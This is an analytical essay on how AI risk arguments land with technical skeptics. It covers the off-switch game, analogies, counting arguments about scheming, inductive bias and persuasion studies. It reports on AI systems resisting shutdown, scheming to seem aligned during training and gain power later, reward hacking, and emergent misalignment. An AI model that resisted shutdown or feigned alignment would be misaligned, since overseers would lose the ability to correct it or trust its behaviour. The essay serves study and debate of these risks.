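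Disabling the switch can even be the right choice. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Later work reaches similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot leaves the switch working.

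An engineer could still object that the hardest part is training a robot to pursue what is good for the human, and the game assumes this has already been done. Nobody has explained how to do it. The robot also becomes more confident as it learns about the human, so it has less and less reason to defer.

The assumption that matters most for modern AI is that the robot plans. Gradient descent makes behavior that scored well more likely, but it doesn't install the reward as a goal. A robot that learned its route to the kitchen by trial and error, and never met anyone who used the off switch, might have no tendency to disable it. Alex Turner, who later proved theorems about when seeking power is the best strategy, calls the Facebook debate "really, really confused" in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. Turner thinks the participants should have discussed how likely it is that power-seeking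 is optimal, or that a system learns it. Turner has since added a warning that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception.

Russell's argument refutes the claim that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to resist shutdown. It doesn't show that AI systems will resist, or that they would succeed, which Field's academics doubted more. In 2019, LeCun could also say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That reply is much weaker now that companies sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

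### Aliens, ants, demons and evolution

Analogies usually leave out even more than these thought experiments. Russell has compared building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, and the journalist Ezra Klein has compared it to summoning something through a portal. Others point out that people who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants. Ajeya Cotra, whose essay the 2022 raters ranked near the bottom, has compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that could tear your face off as an adult.

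| Comparison | What it shows could happen | What a technical reader may find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | A capable mind could be very unlike ours | AI systems learn from human writing |
| Ants | Great harm doesn't require hatred | Ants didn't design, test or train people |
| A summoned demon | People could start something they can't control | Developers can stop partway and change the system |
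| A chimpanzee | Good behavior could end when the animal becomes strong | Training changes the system's behavior directly |

Matthew Barnett objects to most analogies for AI risk. He says people often mistake them for arguments, or intend them as arguments, although they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work. He also accuses speakers of choosing the analogy that suits them. Instead of a chimpanzee, Cotra could have picked a golden retriever, which also grows up among people and rarely attacks its owner. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee works well for showing that misalignment is possible, but he sees no reason to prefer it to the dog for showing that misalignment is plausible.

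One reply is that everybody reasons this way. Barnett himself expects developers to shape AI systems to fit into human society, extrapolating from current trends. A commenter pointed out that this also rests on intuition, without an explicit model, and that an analogy at least makes clear what the speaker is comparing. That is a reasonable defense of analogies, though it does little to justify using only one. Comparing the chimpanzee with the retriever raises the more useful question of what makes the dog safe. Breeders selected dogs for friendliness over many generations, and dogs are also weaker than their owners. Developers can try to select for friendliness in AI systems too, but they can't rely on those systems being weaker than people.

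The evolution analogy is more technical because it involves a process similar to training. Natural selection favored genes that led to more descendants, yet people use contraception and eat food that makes them ill. Similarly, training an AI to do one thing might produce a system that aims at another. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares adds that this could be hard to notice in advance. Someone watching early humans gorge on honeycomb might have suspected that they had a sweet tooth, but the problem only became obvious once people were smart enough to create more options.

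Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5% in 2023, thinks the analogy fails for several reasons:

- People who grew up in prehistoric times and people who grow up near an ice cream shop have learned in different surroundings. The comparison therefore involves two separate training runs, not one system that behaves differently after training.
- Natural selection acts on genes, which influence behavior only indirectly. The human genome has about three billion letters and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't set each connection. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network.
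- Prehistoric people had no ice cream, so natural selection couldn't discourage eating it. Developers can penalize behavior they don't want.
- Prehistoric people had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make them aim for it. Language models do learn concepts of human values.

A defender can answer the point about separate training runs by looking at the genes instead of the people, since the genes behind a taste for sugar spread in one environment and now operate in another. And developers can only penalize behavior they notice or think to test for, as the honeycomb example illustrates. But these answers don't affect the points about indirectness and concepts, which both suggest that developers have more control than natural selection had.

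The evolution analogy still shows that an optimization process can produce intelligent beings that don't pursue what the process selected for. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because evolution is a single case and differs from gradient descent in important ways.

### Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

Cegłowski gave the *Superintelligence* talk to programmers in Zagreb in October 2016. He began with the six premises of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, then retold the argument as a story about a robot that tries to be funny. The robot improves itself over a weekend, and on Monday it tells a joke so good that humanity dies laughing. Cegłowski said he wanted to "vaccinate" the audience.

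The talk then refuted the argument at length, much as McGuire did in his inoculation experiments. Nobody tested the audience, but if McGuire's results carry over, it should have become harder to persuade with stories like Bostrom's. The audience may also have become more resistant to new arguments, such as one about how training works, although McGuire's experiments gave mixed results on that.

In 2017, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* sorted the talk into 11 "inside" arguments about whether the claim is true and 11 "outside" arguments about the people and culture around it. The inside arguments vary in quality:

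- Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so intelligence doesn't guarantee control. MIRI replies that people are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats, and that software with an internet connection could simply pay someone to catch the cat.
- Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and now use poison and birth control.
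- Cegłowski's roommate was brilliant and spent his time playing World of Warcraft. MIRI agrees that an AI could have limited ambitions, but thinks developers would have to work out how to build one, because companies profit more from systems that do more.
- Programmers can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't manage to program ethics into a machine. MIRI agrees and recommends designs that don't need to be perfect. This is an objection to a proposed solution, and it makes powerful AI sound more dangerous.

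In his outside arguments, Cegłowski compares concern about AI to a religion for people who don't believe in God, and complains about rich men who think they are Batman and believers who expect immortality. MIRI answers that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, so people have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. Likewise, most people who think they can fly are wrong, but anyone who had bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost.

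But Cegłowski has a better reason for distrusting clever arguments. He calls himself an "incredibly persuadable person" and used to drive home at night terrified by radio programs about UFOs. Someone who knows this about themselves can sensibly discount any argument that merely sounds convincing. Evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's skill might change that person's mind, but a better argument won't, because they expect a false claim from very smart people to sound convincing too.

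Two of the arguments MIRI classifies as "outside" are about AI risk itself. One is that people understand minds about as well as alchemists understood matter. The other is that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", which Cegłowski called inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". That was a fair complaint in 2016, but researchers can now run experiments on AI agents. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) still recommended the talk, but left the words about current technology out of its quotation. Objections to AI risk can lose their qualifications as they spread, as Bostrom's story did.

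The talk also shows that some skeptics know more than the simplified argument. Cegłowski had engaged with Bostrom's book-length case and still rejected it. MIRI praised him for laying out the full argument well and corrected only minor points. For example, Bostrom considers self-improvement a useful step toward many goals, not something every AI will want.

### What the rejected explanations have in common

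Most of these explanations start with a machine that already has a dangerous goal and don't explain how training would produce that goal. The evolution analogy is the exception, and Pope answered it with specific claims about gradient descent instead of ridicule. This is only one case, and Pope already worked on alignment, but it suggests that technical readers will discuss a mechanism if the explanation includes one.

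The popular versions also seem to depend on careless engineers. Someone orders paperclips without setting a limit, or sends out a robot that values coffee above human life. An engineer immediately thinks of a fix, and may also feel insulted. In the Facebook debate, both LeCun and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build such a thing. A stronger explanation would begin with competent engineers who have added the obvious safeguard, then show how that safeguard could still fail, as with the robot that locks the door.

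Another common problem is vivid detail that the argument doesn't need. The iron in human blood, the button that switches off the human and the portal for demons all make a story more memorable, but they are easy for a critic to attack. The speakers also rarely say whether they mean that something could happen or that it probably will, so a critic can refute a forecast when the speaker only meant to defend a possibility.

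These features come from explanations that critics chose to attack in public. Explanations that persuaded technical readers may share some of them, but nobody has compared the two groups. Simplicity alone doesn't seem to be the problem. The off-switch game has two players and a handful of possible moves, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves out almost everything about real conflicts. But the off-switch game's assumptions are explicit, so a reader who thinks it makes people too rational can change that assumption and recalculate.

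## Does it follow that most AIs that pass their training are misaligned?

Some simple explanations of AI risk do describe training. In his essay "Deadly By Default", Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, draws the tests an AI has to pass as teal lines and the AI as a black shape that grows around them. The developers want one simple shape, but many other shapes also fit the lines, including strange ones that bulge out wherever no line stops them. Sabien concludes that many different systems would behave properly in training, and that most of them don't resemble what the programmers intended.

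This is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because it occurs in most of the possibilities consistent with the evidence. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer who thinks the danger is real and has donated to MIRI, replied that the picture leaves out inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit its training data equally well. This bias can make the intended system much more or much less likely than one would infer from the count.

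### Three inputs, 256 rules

Suppose a company trains a small network to decide whether to release a software update. The network receives three yes-or-no facts: whether the update passed its tests, whether a human reviewer approved it, and whether an AI reviewer approved it. These facts can combine in $2^3 = 8$ ways, or cases. A rule gives either "release" or "hold" for each case, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

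The company has training examples of only six of the eight cases. Its records contain no update that passed its tests without any approval, and none that failed its tests but got both approvals. A rule that fits the six known cases can give either answer in each of the other two, so $2^2 = 4$ rules fit the examples. The lengths in the table are invented and stand for the number of bits needed to write each rule in some programming language.

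| Rule | Passed tests, no approval | Failed tests, both approvals | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only: release if the tests passed | Release | Hold | 3 |
| Tests plus approval: release if the tests passed and at least one reviewer approved | Hold | Hold | 6 |
| Tests or approvals: release if the tests passed or both reviewers approved | Release | Release | 6 |
| Any two: release if at least two of the three facts are "yes" | Hold | Release | 8 |

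If the company wants "tests only", counting gives it a 25% chance of getting that rule. That chance falls quickly as the number of missing cases grows. Ten missing cases would leave 1,024 rules, only one of them intended.

Davis's objection is that learning methods don't treat these rules equally. A standard way to represent a preference for simplicity is to weight each rule by 2 to the power of minus its length:

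$$P(\text{tests only}) = \frac{2^{-3}}{2^{-3}+2^{-6}+2^{-6}+2^{-8}} \approx 0.78.$$

This weighting is also a way of counting programs, where each program is 8 bits filled in at random. A rule that needs 3 bits leaves the other 5 free, so $2^5 = 32$ programs implement it. Each of the two 6-bit rules has 4 programs, and the 8-bit rule has one. Of the 41 programs that fit the company's records, 32 follow "tests only", which is 78%.

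Now suppose the company wanted "tests plus approval". The records and the network are the same as before, so "tests only" still has a 78% chance. The intended rule has about a 10% chance (4 of the 41 programs), so the network will probably release updates that nobody approved.

Counting the rules gives 25% whichever rule the company wants, which is far too pessimistic in one case and too optimistic in the other. The right estimate depends on which of the fitting rules is simplest, and counting them doesn't show that.

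More training data can help, but only if it covers the right case:

| Training data and assumption | Chance of "tests only" if the company wants it | Chance of "tests plus approval" if the company wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Six cases, all fitting rules equally likely | 25% | 25% |
| Six cases, simpler rules more likely | 78% | 10% |
| Same, plus an update that failed its tests but got both approvals | 89% | 11% |
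| Same six, plus an update that passed its tests without approval | 89% | 80% |

A company that wants "tests plus approval" can raise its chances of getting it from 10% to 80% by adding one of the two missing examples, while adding the other barely changes them. Its chances therefore depend largely on whether anyone there realizes which example is needed.

The result also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for majority votes, "any two" might be the shortest rule. To apply the example to AI, researchers therefore have to measure which rules neural networks tend to learn.

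### What real networks prefer

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this example in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ rules fit those 64 cases, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Ordinary networks did much better than chance when the target rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

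The strength of the preference for simple rules matters because complex rules far outnumber simple ones. The number of rules with a shortest description of $K$ bits grows roughly as $2^K$. In ordinary networks, the probability of each rule falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, so the two effects cancel and complex rules don't swamp the simple ones.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the preference for simple rules by starting some networks with larger random parameters. The simplest rules were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average rule, but this was not enough to outweigh the number of complex rules, and these networks made many more mistakes on simple targets. Because they changed the preference and kept the task the same, this is good evidence that the preference causes the success.

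Sabien accepted that networks favor simple functions but doubted that a "bias toward" them was strong enough to remove the problem. These results partly support that doubt, since even an enormous preference can be too weak. In ordinary networks, though, the preference is strong enough to defeat the simple counting argument.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that even before training, networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, because many more parameter settings produce them. Training then seems to find functions that are common among the settings that fit the data, an idea called the volume hypothesis.

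In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose tested the idea on larger networks. They estimate that the chance of randomly picking parameters that make a network behave like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also found that networks that do badly on new data occupy smaller regions than networks that do well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same for image classifiers, even when the bad networks were produced by adding only about 3% mislabeled images. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training picks networks exactly in proportion to the size of their regions.

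All of this counts against Sabien's strange, bulging shapes, but much less against a simple shape that is wrong. The rule "release if the tests passed" is simple and works well on new cases of the usual kind, but it is still wrong if the company also wanted an approval. Mingard and colleagues found that the rule their ordinary networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

### Whether training is predictable

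Davis thinks the picture of many shapes also wrongly suggests that the result of training is close to random. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares co-wrote, claims that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently each time it is trained. In 2006, someone could reasonably have believed this about neural networks, but researchers have since found a good deal of regularity. Davis cites Draxler and colleagues (2018), who showed that a continuous path of good solutions connects the results of separate training runs, and Moschella and colleagues (2022), who found that models trained on different data can represent information in much the same way.

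Developers can teach a chatbot to follow instructions with examples in English, and it will follow them in other languages too. Davis argues that this would be hard to explain if the result of training were unpredictable.

The regularity has limits. Mingard and colleagues trained each kind of network from 1,000 different random starting points, and even the ordinary networks, which favor simple rules, learned many different rules. So we can roughly predict the kind of result training will produce, but not every detail. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the unpredictable details are dangerous.

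Recent work on language models supports both sides. If developers train a chatbot further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that general malice is a more stable and efficient solution than giving bad advice only about medicine. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the same project, says the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere to get one that misbehaved only on medical questions.

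The path training takes seems to matter little here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one kind of harmful data. None produced a better-behaved model that fit the data equally well. Davis would expect this, although 29 failed attempts on one model can't show that no such solution exists.

But experts failed to predict emergent misalignment when researchers surveyed them beforehand. A result can follow regularly from the data and still surprise the people who chose the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length, which few developers would have expected to matter so much. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of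 misalignment and recovery.

### What Sabien and Davis still disagree about

In reply to the point about simplicity, Sabien argues that developers test only some aspects of an AI's behavior. A tiger's bright orange coat stands out to people, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection didn't eliminate the color. Training could likewise produce an AI whose behavior is simple in every respect the tests measure but strange in others.

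A colleague of Sabien's at MIRI replied more directly that a preference for simple functions gives no reason to expect harmless ones. Nobody knows what the simplest function that fits a future training set will be, and it may look weird to people because it reflects patterns in the data that they can't see. The colleague therefore thought that mentioning inductive bias would add a detail without changing the conclusion.

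Davis agreed that the conclusion might be true, and had never claimed that aligning a superintelligent AI would be easy, but objected that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Davis compared the argument to "All squares are quadrilaterals; all rectangles are quadrilaterals; therefore, all squares are rectangles." Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the reasoning is invalid, because replacing "squares" with "trapezoids" keeps the premises true and makes the conclusion false.

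Davis is right about this. In the software update example, the premise that most fitting rules are unintended is true whichever rule the company wants, but the company's chance of success is 78% or 10% depending on the rule. Because the premise is true in both situations, it can't be used to show which one applies.

If the problem is that developers don't know which data would produce the behavior they want, they can look for missing cases and for bad behavior that earns a high score. If training were a lottery, better data would help little, and they could only test the result and hope. Davis expects finding these problems to get harder as developers rely less on human writing and more on rewards, and as AI systems train other systems on data that people have no time to read.

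What remains is mostly a disagreement about the starting assumption. Sabien thinks the only sane one is that developers don't know how to choose the right data, and that anyone who wants to build a powerful AI should have to show otherwise. This is a reasonable standard for safety engineering, where the builder of a bridge has to show that it will stand. But it says who should supply the evidence, and an engineer who asks how likely failure is still hasn't had an answer. (The two also disagreed about which readers such an essay should be for.)

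### A parody with addition problems

The best-known attack on counting arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). Pope also criticized the evolution analogy. The paper responds to a counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, because almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

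Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of this argument. A network that gives correct answers to new problems has to follow a specific function, while one that has only memorized its training examples can do anything on new problems. There are therefore "more" memorizers, so by the same reasoning, training should produce one.

They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

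$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Almost all of these get nearly every new problem wrong, yet the network learned to solve new problems. Networks that fail on new data can also be built. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data but no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that was right 98.5% of the time.

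They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favor some of them. It works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they choose a random distance from the center along a radius, and 1/4 if they choose its midpoint at random. Each method treats different things as equally likely, so the question has no definite answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen.

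Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* is blunter and compares the argument to one that creationists use. Creationists count a protein's possible sequences, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. The comparison is a fair criticism of the simplest version of the counting argument, because natural selection and gradient descent both search in ways that make some outcomes far likelier than others. Critics of simple explanations worry about provoking this kind of contempt, although nobody knows what Gyges thought about AI risk before hearing the argument.

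### Does the parody also refute better versions?

Evan Hubinger and others make a common reply, that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Counting this way gives simple functions more weight, as when "tests only" had 32 of the 41 programs, and it correctly predicts that a network can learn to add. This repairs the method, but to show that it predicts misalignment, someone still has to show that unintended goals also get a large share of the programs.

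In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that most AIs that pass their training would be misaligned. Writing "the goal is helpfulness" takes more space than writing "the goal is" and filling in the rest at random. Suppose 10 bits specify the goal. That allows 1,024 goals, and if only one is intended, a system with a random goal has about a 0.1% chance of having it.

In the software update example, another training case could rule out the wrong rules, but here it might not. If the system can already plan, knows it is in training and wants to be released, it will give the right answers whichever of the 1,024 goals it has. More training cases of the same kind then won't eliminate any of those goals, and counting them becomes relevant again.

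Byrnes's reply depends on assumptions that an engineer can dispute:

- It assumes that the goal is a separate part of the system, which could hold one content as easily as another. Belrose and Pope think AI systems learn many habits that depend on the situation, and that "goal" is a name people give to the resulting pattern. Carlsmith answers that people do represent goals explicitly, such as getting to New York, and that an AI capable of similar planning might too.
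- It takes planning and deception for granted. Byrnes says that counting provides negligible evidence for doom if this kind of scheming isn't already a realistic possibility for other reasons.
- Deceiving people takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. If training favors fast computations as well as short descriptions, honest systems have an advantage. Byrnes agrees, but thinks the advantage could be tiny.

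Davis first gave Belrose and Pope's essay a "very grudging" score of +9 for pointing out that counting arguments seem to predict that networks can't generalize, but lowered it to +1 after reading Byrnes. Davis also acknowledged having silently assumed that networks favor fast computations.

Carlsmith defends a vaguer version of the argument. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. You should think there's a substantial chance he went to a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he plays golf, even though the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, should hardly change this. Similarly, the fact that networks don't just memorize doesn't show that they won't scheme. To show that, someone would have to identify what training favors and show that schemers lack it.

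This is a good point, but it doesn't make the vague argument any more precise. Learning that Bob's choices don't follow the number of options should at least make you less confident about dinner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a similar middle position. It argues that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. It notes that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain tissue without legs. In practice, intelligent animals usually have legs because of how evolution selects.

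A commenter replied that almost any way of dividing up the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless it builds in very specific information. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". Training does supply such information, through trillions of words of human writing, so that share before training is weak evidence about whether most AIs that pass training are misaligned.

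Belrose and Pope also go too far when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming only removes that argument's contribution to the estimate. Suppose an engineer puts the chance at 10%, partly because the counting argument tripled the odds. Removing that argument divides the odds by three, which lowers the chance to 3.6%. To get from there to 0.1%, the engineer needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AI systems don't scheme as if they do.

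They briefly offer some reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer. Networks behave somewhat like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning, and they prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer has to switch its behavior completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. The point about shallow networks is weaker now than in 2024, because current models can write out long chains of reasoning step by step, but the point about sudden switches still deserves an answer.

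### A version that survives the objection

A repaired argument doesn't need to count anything:

1. Training shapes how a system behaves in the cases that developers supply.
2. Of the rules that fit those cases, networks tend to learn simple ones.
3. Some simple rule may fit all the cases without being what the developers intended.
4. Developers don't know every case that would tell the two rules apart.
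5. A system that has learned the unintended rule will behave well until it meets one of those cases.

The original picture left out step 2, and the argument now depends mostly on step 3. The standard example is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same location. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Going to that location was a simple rule that had fit every training level.

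*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes something similar in language models. The reward was correct in every training example, so a developer who checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing to fix. But the reward was also tied to the position of the answer, and the models' behavior then shifted even on kinds of data they had never trained on.

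*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* gives a general reason to expect such failures. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems like vision, so a very simple solution to one of them is more likely to be a shortcut that works only on data like the training set. If so, the preference for simplicity that helps a network learn addition could hurt it on harder tasks, and acting in people's interests is surely one of them.

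The main evidence on the other side comes from the same video game. Davis points out that putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Astronomically many odd rules would also have fit those levels, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. Similarly, in the software update example, one well-chosen case raised the chance of the intended rule from 10% to 80%. But the researchers working with the video game already knew what was wrong, because they had designed the problem.

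No theorem shows that most AIs that pass their training are misaligned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both in every training situation. It shows that training in such an environment *may* produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Sabien's picture implies that it probably will, and only evidence about which goals networks learn can justify that stronger claim.

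The repaired argument also falls well short of showing that AI could cause a catastrophe. An agent that runs to the wrong end of a video game is useless and harmless. To argue that AI is dangerous, a speaker still has to explain why an unintended rule would lead a capable system to seek power, and why people wouldn't stop it in time.

### The explanation rewritten

Sabien's picture fits into one sentence: "Many different AIs could pass the same tests, and most of them aren't the one the developers wanted." A version that meets Davis's objection might go like this:

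Developers train an AI on examples, adjusting it until it handles them well. Many different rules fit the same examples, and training tends to find a simple one, which is why AI often works on cases it has never seen. But the simplest rule isn't always the one the developers wanted. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Moving the coin during training fixes this, but the developers have to think of doing it. Nobody has a full list of the cases missing from the training examples for an AI that writes software or runs a company. Some of those cases, such as a real chance to escape human control, are dangerous to stage. So an AI can pass every test and still have learned the wrong rule, though how often that happens is an open question.

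This version is about 160 words instead of 18. The listener also has to understand that a rule can fit every example and still differ from the intended one elsewhere, and that "simple" means simple for a network, not necessarily for a person. Most engineers already know the first point, and machine learning researchers know both. Anyone else has to rely mostly on the coin example.

The rewrite also drops the word "most", which made the original alarming. An engineer who accepts every sentence of the new version could still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The argument would be more worrying if it included Byrnes's point that a system able to plan might pass every test whatever its goal. But that would take another paragraph, and the engineer would have to accept that such a system is realistic.

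## How much expert skepticism comes from poor explanation?

Belrose and Pope studied Carlsmith's report on scheming before rejecting its counting argument. A simpler or clearer version probably wouldn't have changed their minds. If most skeptical experts are like them, advocates who blame skepticism on bad explanations are working on the wrong problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has twice given skeptics the full case for AI risk, good advocates and plenty of time to see whether they would be persuaded. The results suggest that poor explanation is not the main reason informed skeptics stay skeptical, but they are weak evidence about engineers who have only heard the short version.

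### Two long arguments

The Institute's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. They could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

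But the tournament was a poor test of good explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant remembered teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" who wrote hasty notes and often took more than a week to reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

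So the Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It recruited 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers or general researchers who knew the subject well. The skeptics read a long series of essays making the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

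| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |

The difference between the worried group and the skeptics shrank by a fifth in percentage points. But the worried group's odds were still about 200 times the skeptics' at the end, down from about 330 times at the start.

Even this small change owed little to the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the same reason, which was that governments and the public had started taking AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth raised theirs only to correct a typo.)

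### Whether the skeptics understood the case

Afterwards, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The skeptics' summaries of the case for concern covered rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and companies' incentives to be careless, all of which the worried group also listed. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, apparently wrote from the worried group's point of view, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

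The lists didn't match perfectly. One worried participant argued that survival requires many things to go right, but the skeptics' summaries included no similar argument. The omission could matter because this way of thinking was one of the main differences between the groups.

Also, the researchers themselves judged the summaries to be similar, and they never asked the worried participants whether the skeptics had understood them. Three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied with the skeptical group, and some people complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments.

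### What the result means for engineers

If bad explanations were the main cause of these skeptics' doubts, 80 hours with better ones should have changed their views more. But nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, so the project is good evidence about thoughtful generalists but very weak evidence about people who train neural networks.

For the follow-up, the Institute chose skeptics whose estimates were still below 1% in a tournament designed to change people's minds, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. This makes the group more stubborn than a random sample of skeptics, though probably not by much, since the tournament persuaded so few people.

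The bad-explanation theory could still hold if years of hearing toy arguments had made the skeptics resistant to good ones, but that resistance would have to be very strong. If good arguments would normally multiply the odds by 2.6, as the careful paper did in the earlier example of an engineer, they would raise an estimate of 0.10% to 0.26%. If resistance blocked 37% of the effect, as it did in the Dutch inoculation experiment, the estimate would still reach about 0.18%. For the estimate to end at 0.12%, resistance would have to block about 80% of the effect.

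Experts also often keep their views after a long exchange. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, although the scholars presumably understood both it and its rival well.

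None of this applies to people who barely know the arguments. At the Harvard event, audience members who had heard only a little about them raised their estimates by an average of 12 points in one evening. An engineer who has spent ten minutes on the subject may be closer to them than to the superforecasters. Field's link between familiarity and concern fits this, but it is weak, and either could cause the other.

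### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups, including the skeptics, thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI this powerful exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| It exists by 2100 but people don't deploy it widely | 20% | 4% |
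| AI causes global growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes some very bad outcome in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The "very bad outcomes" included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The groups nearly agreed on how likely these were over a thousand years, but the skeptics expected them much later, which would give people more time to prevent them.

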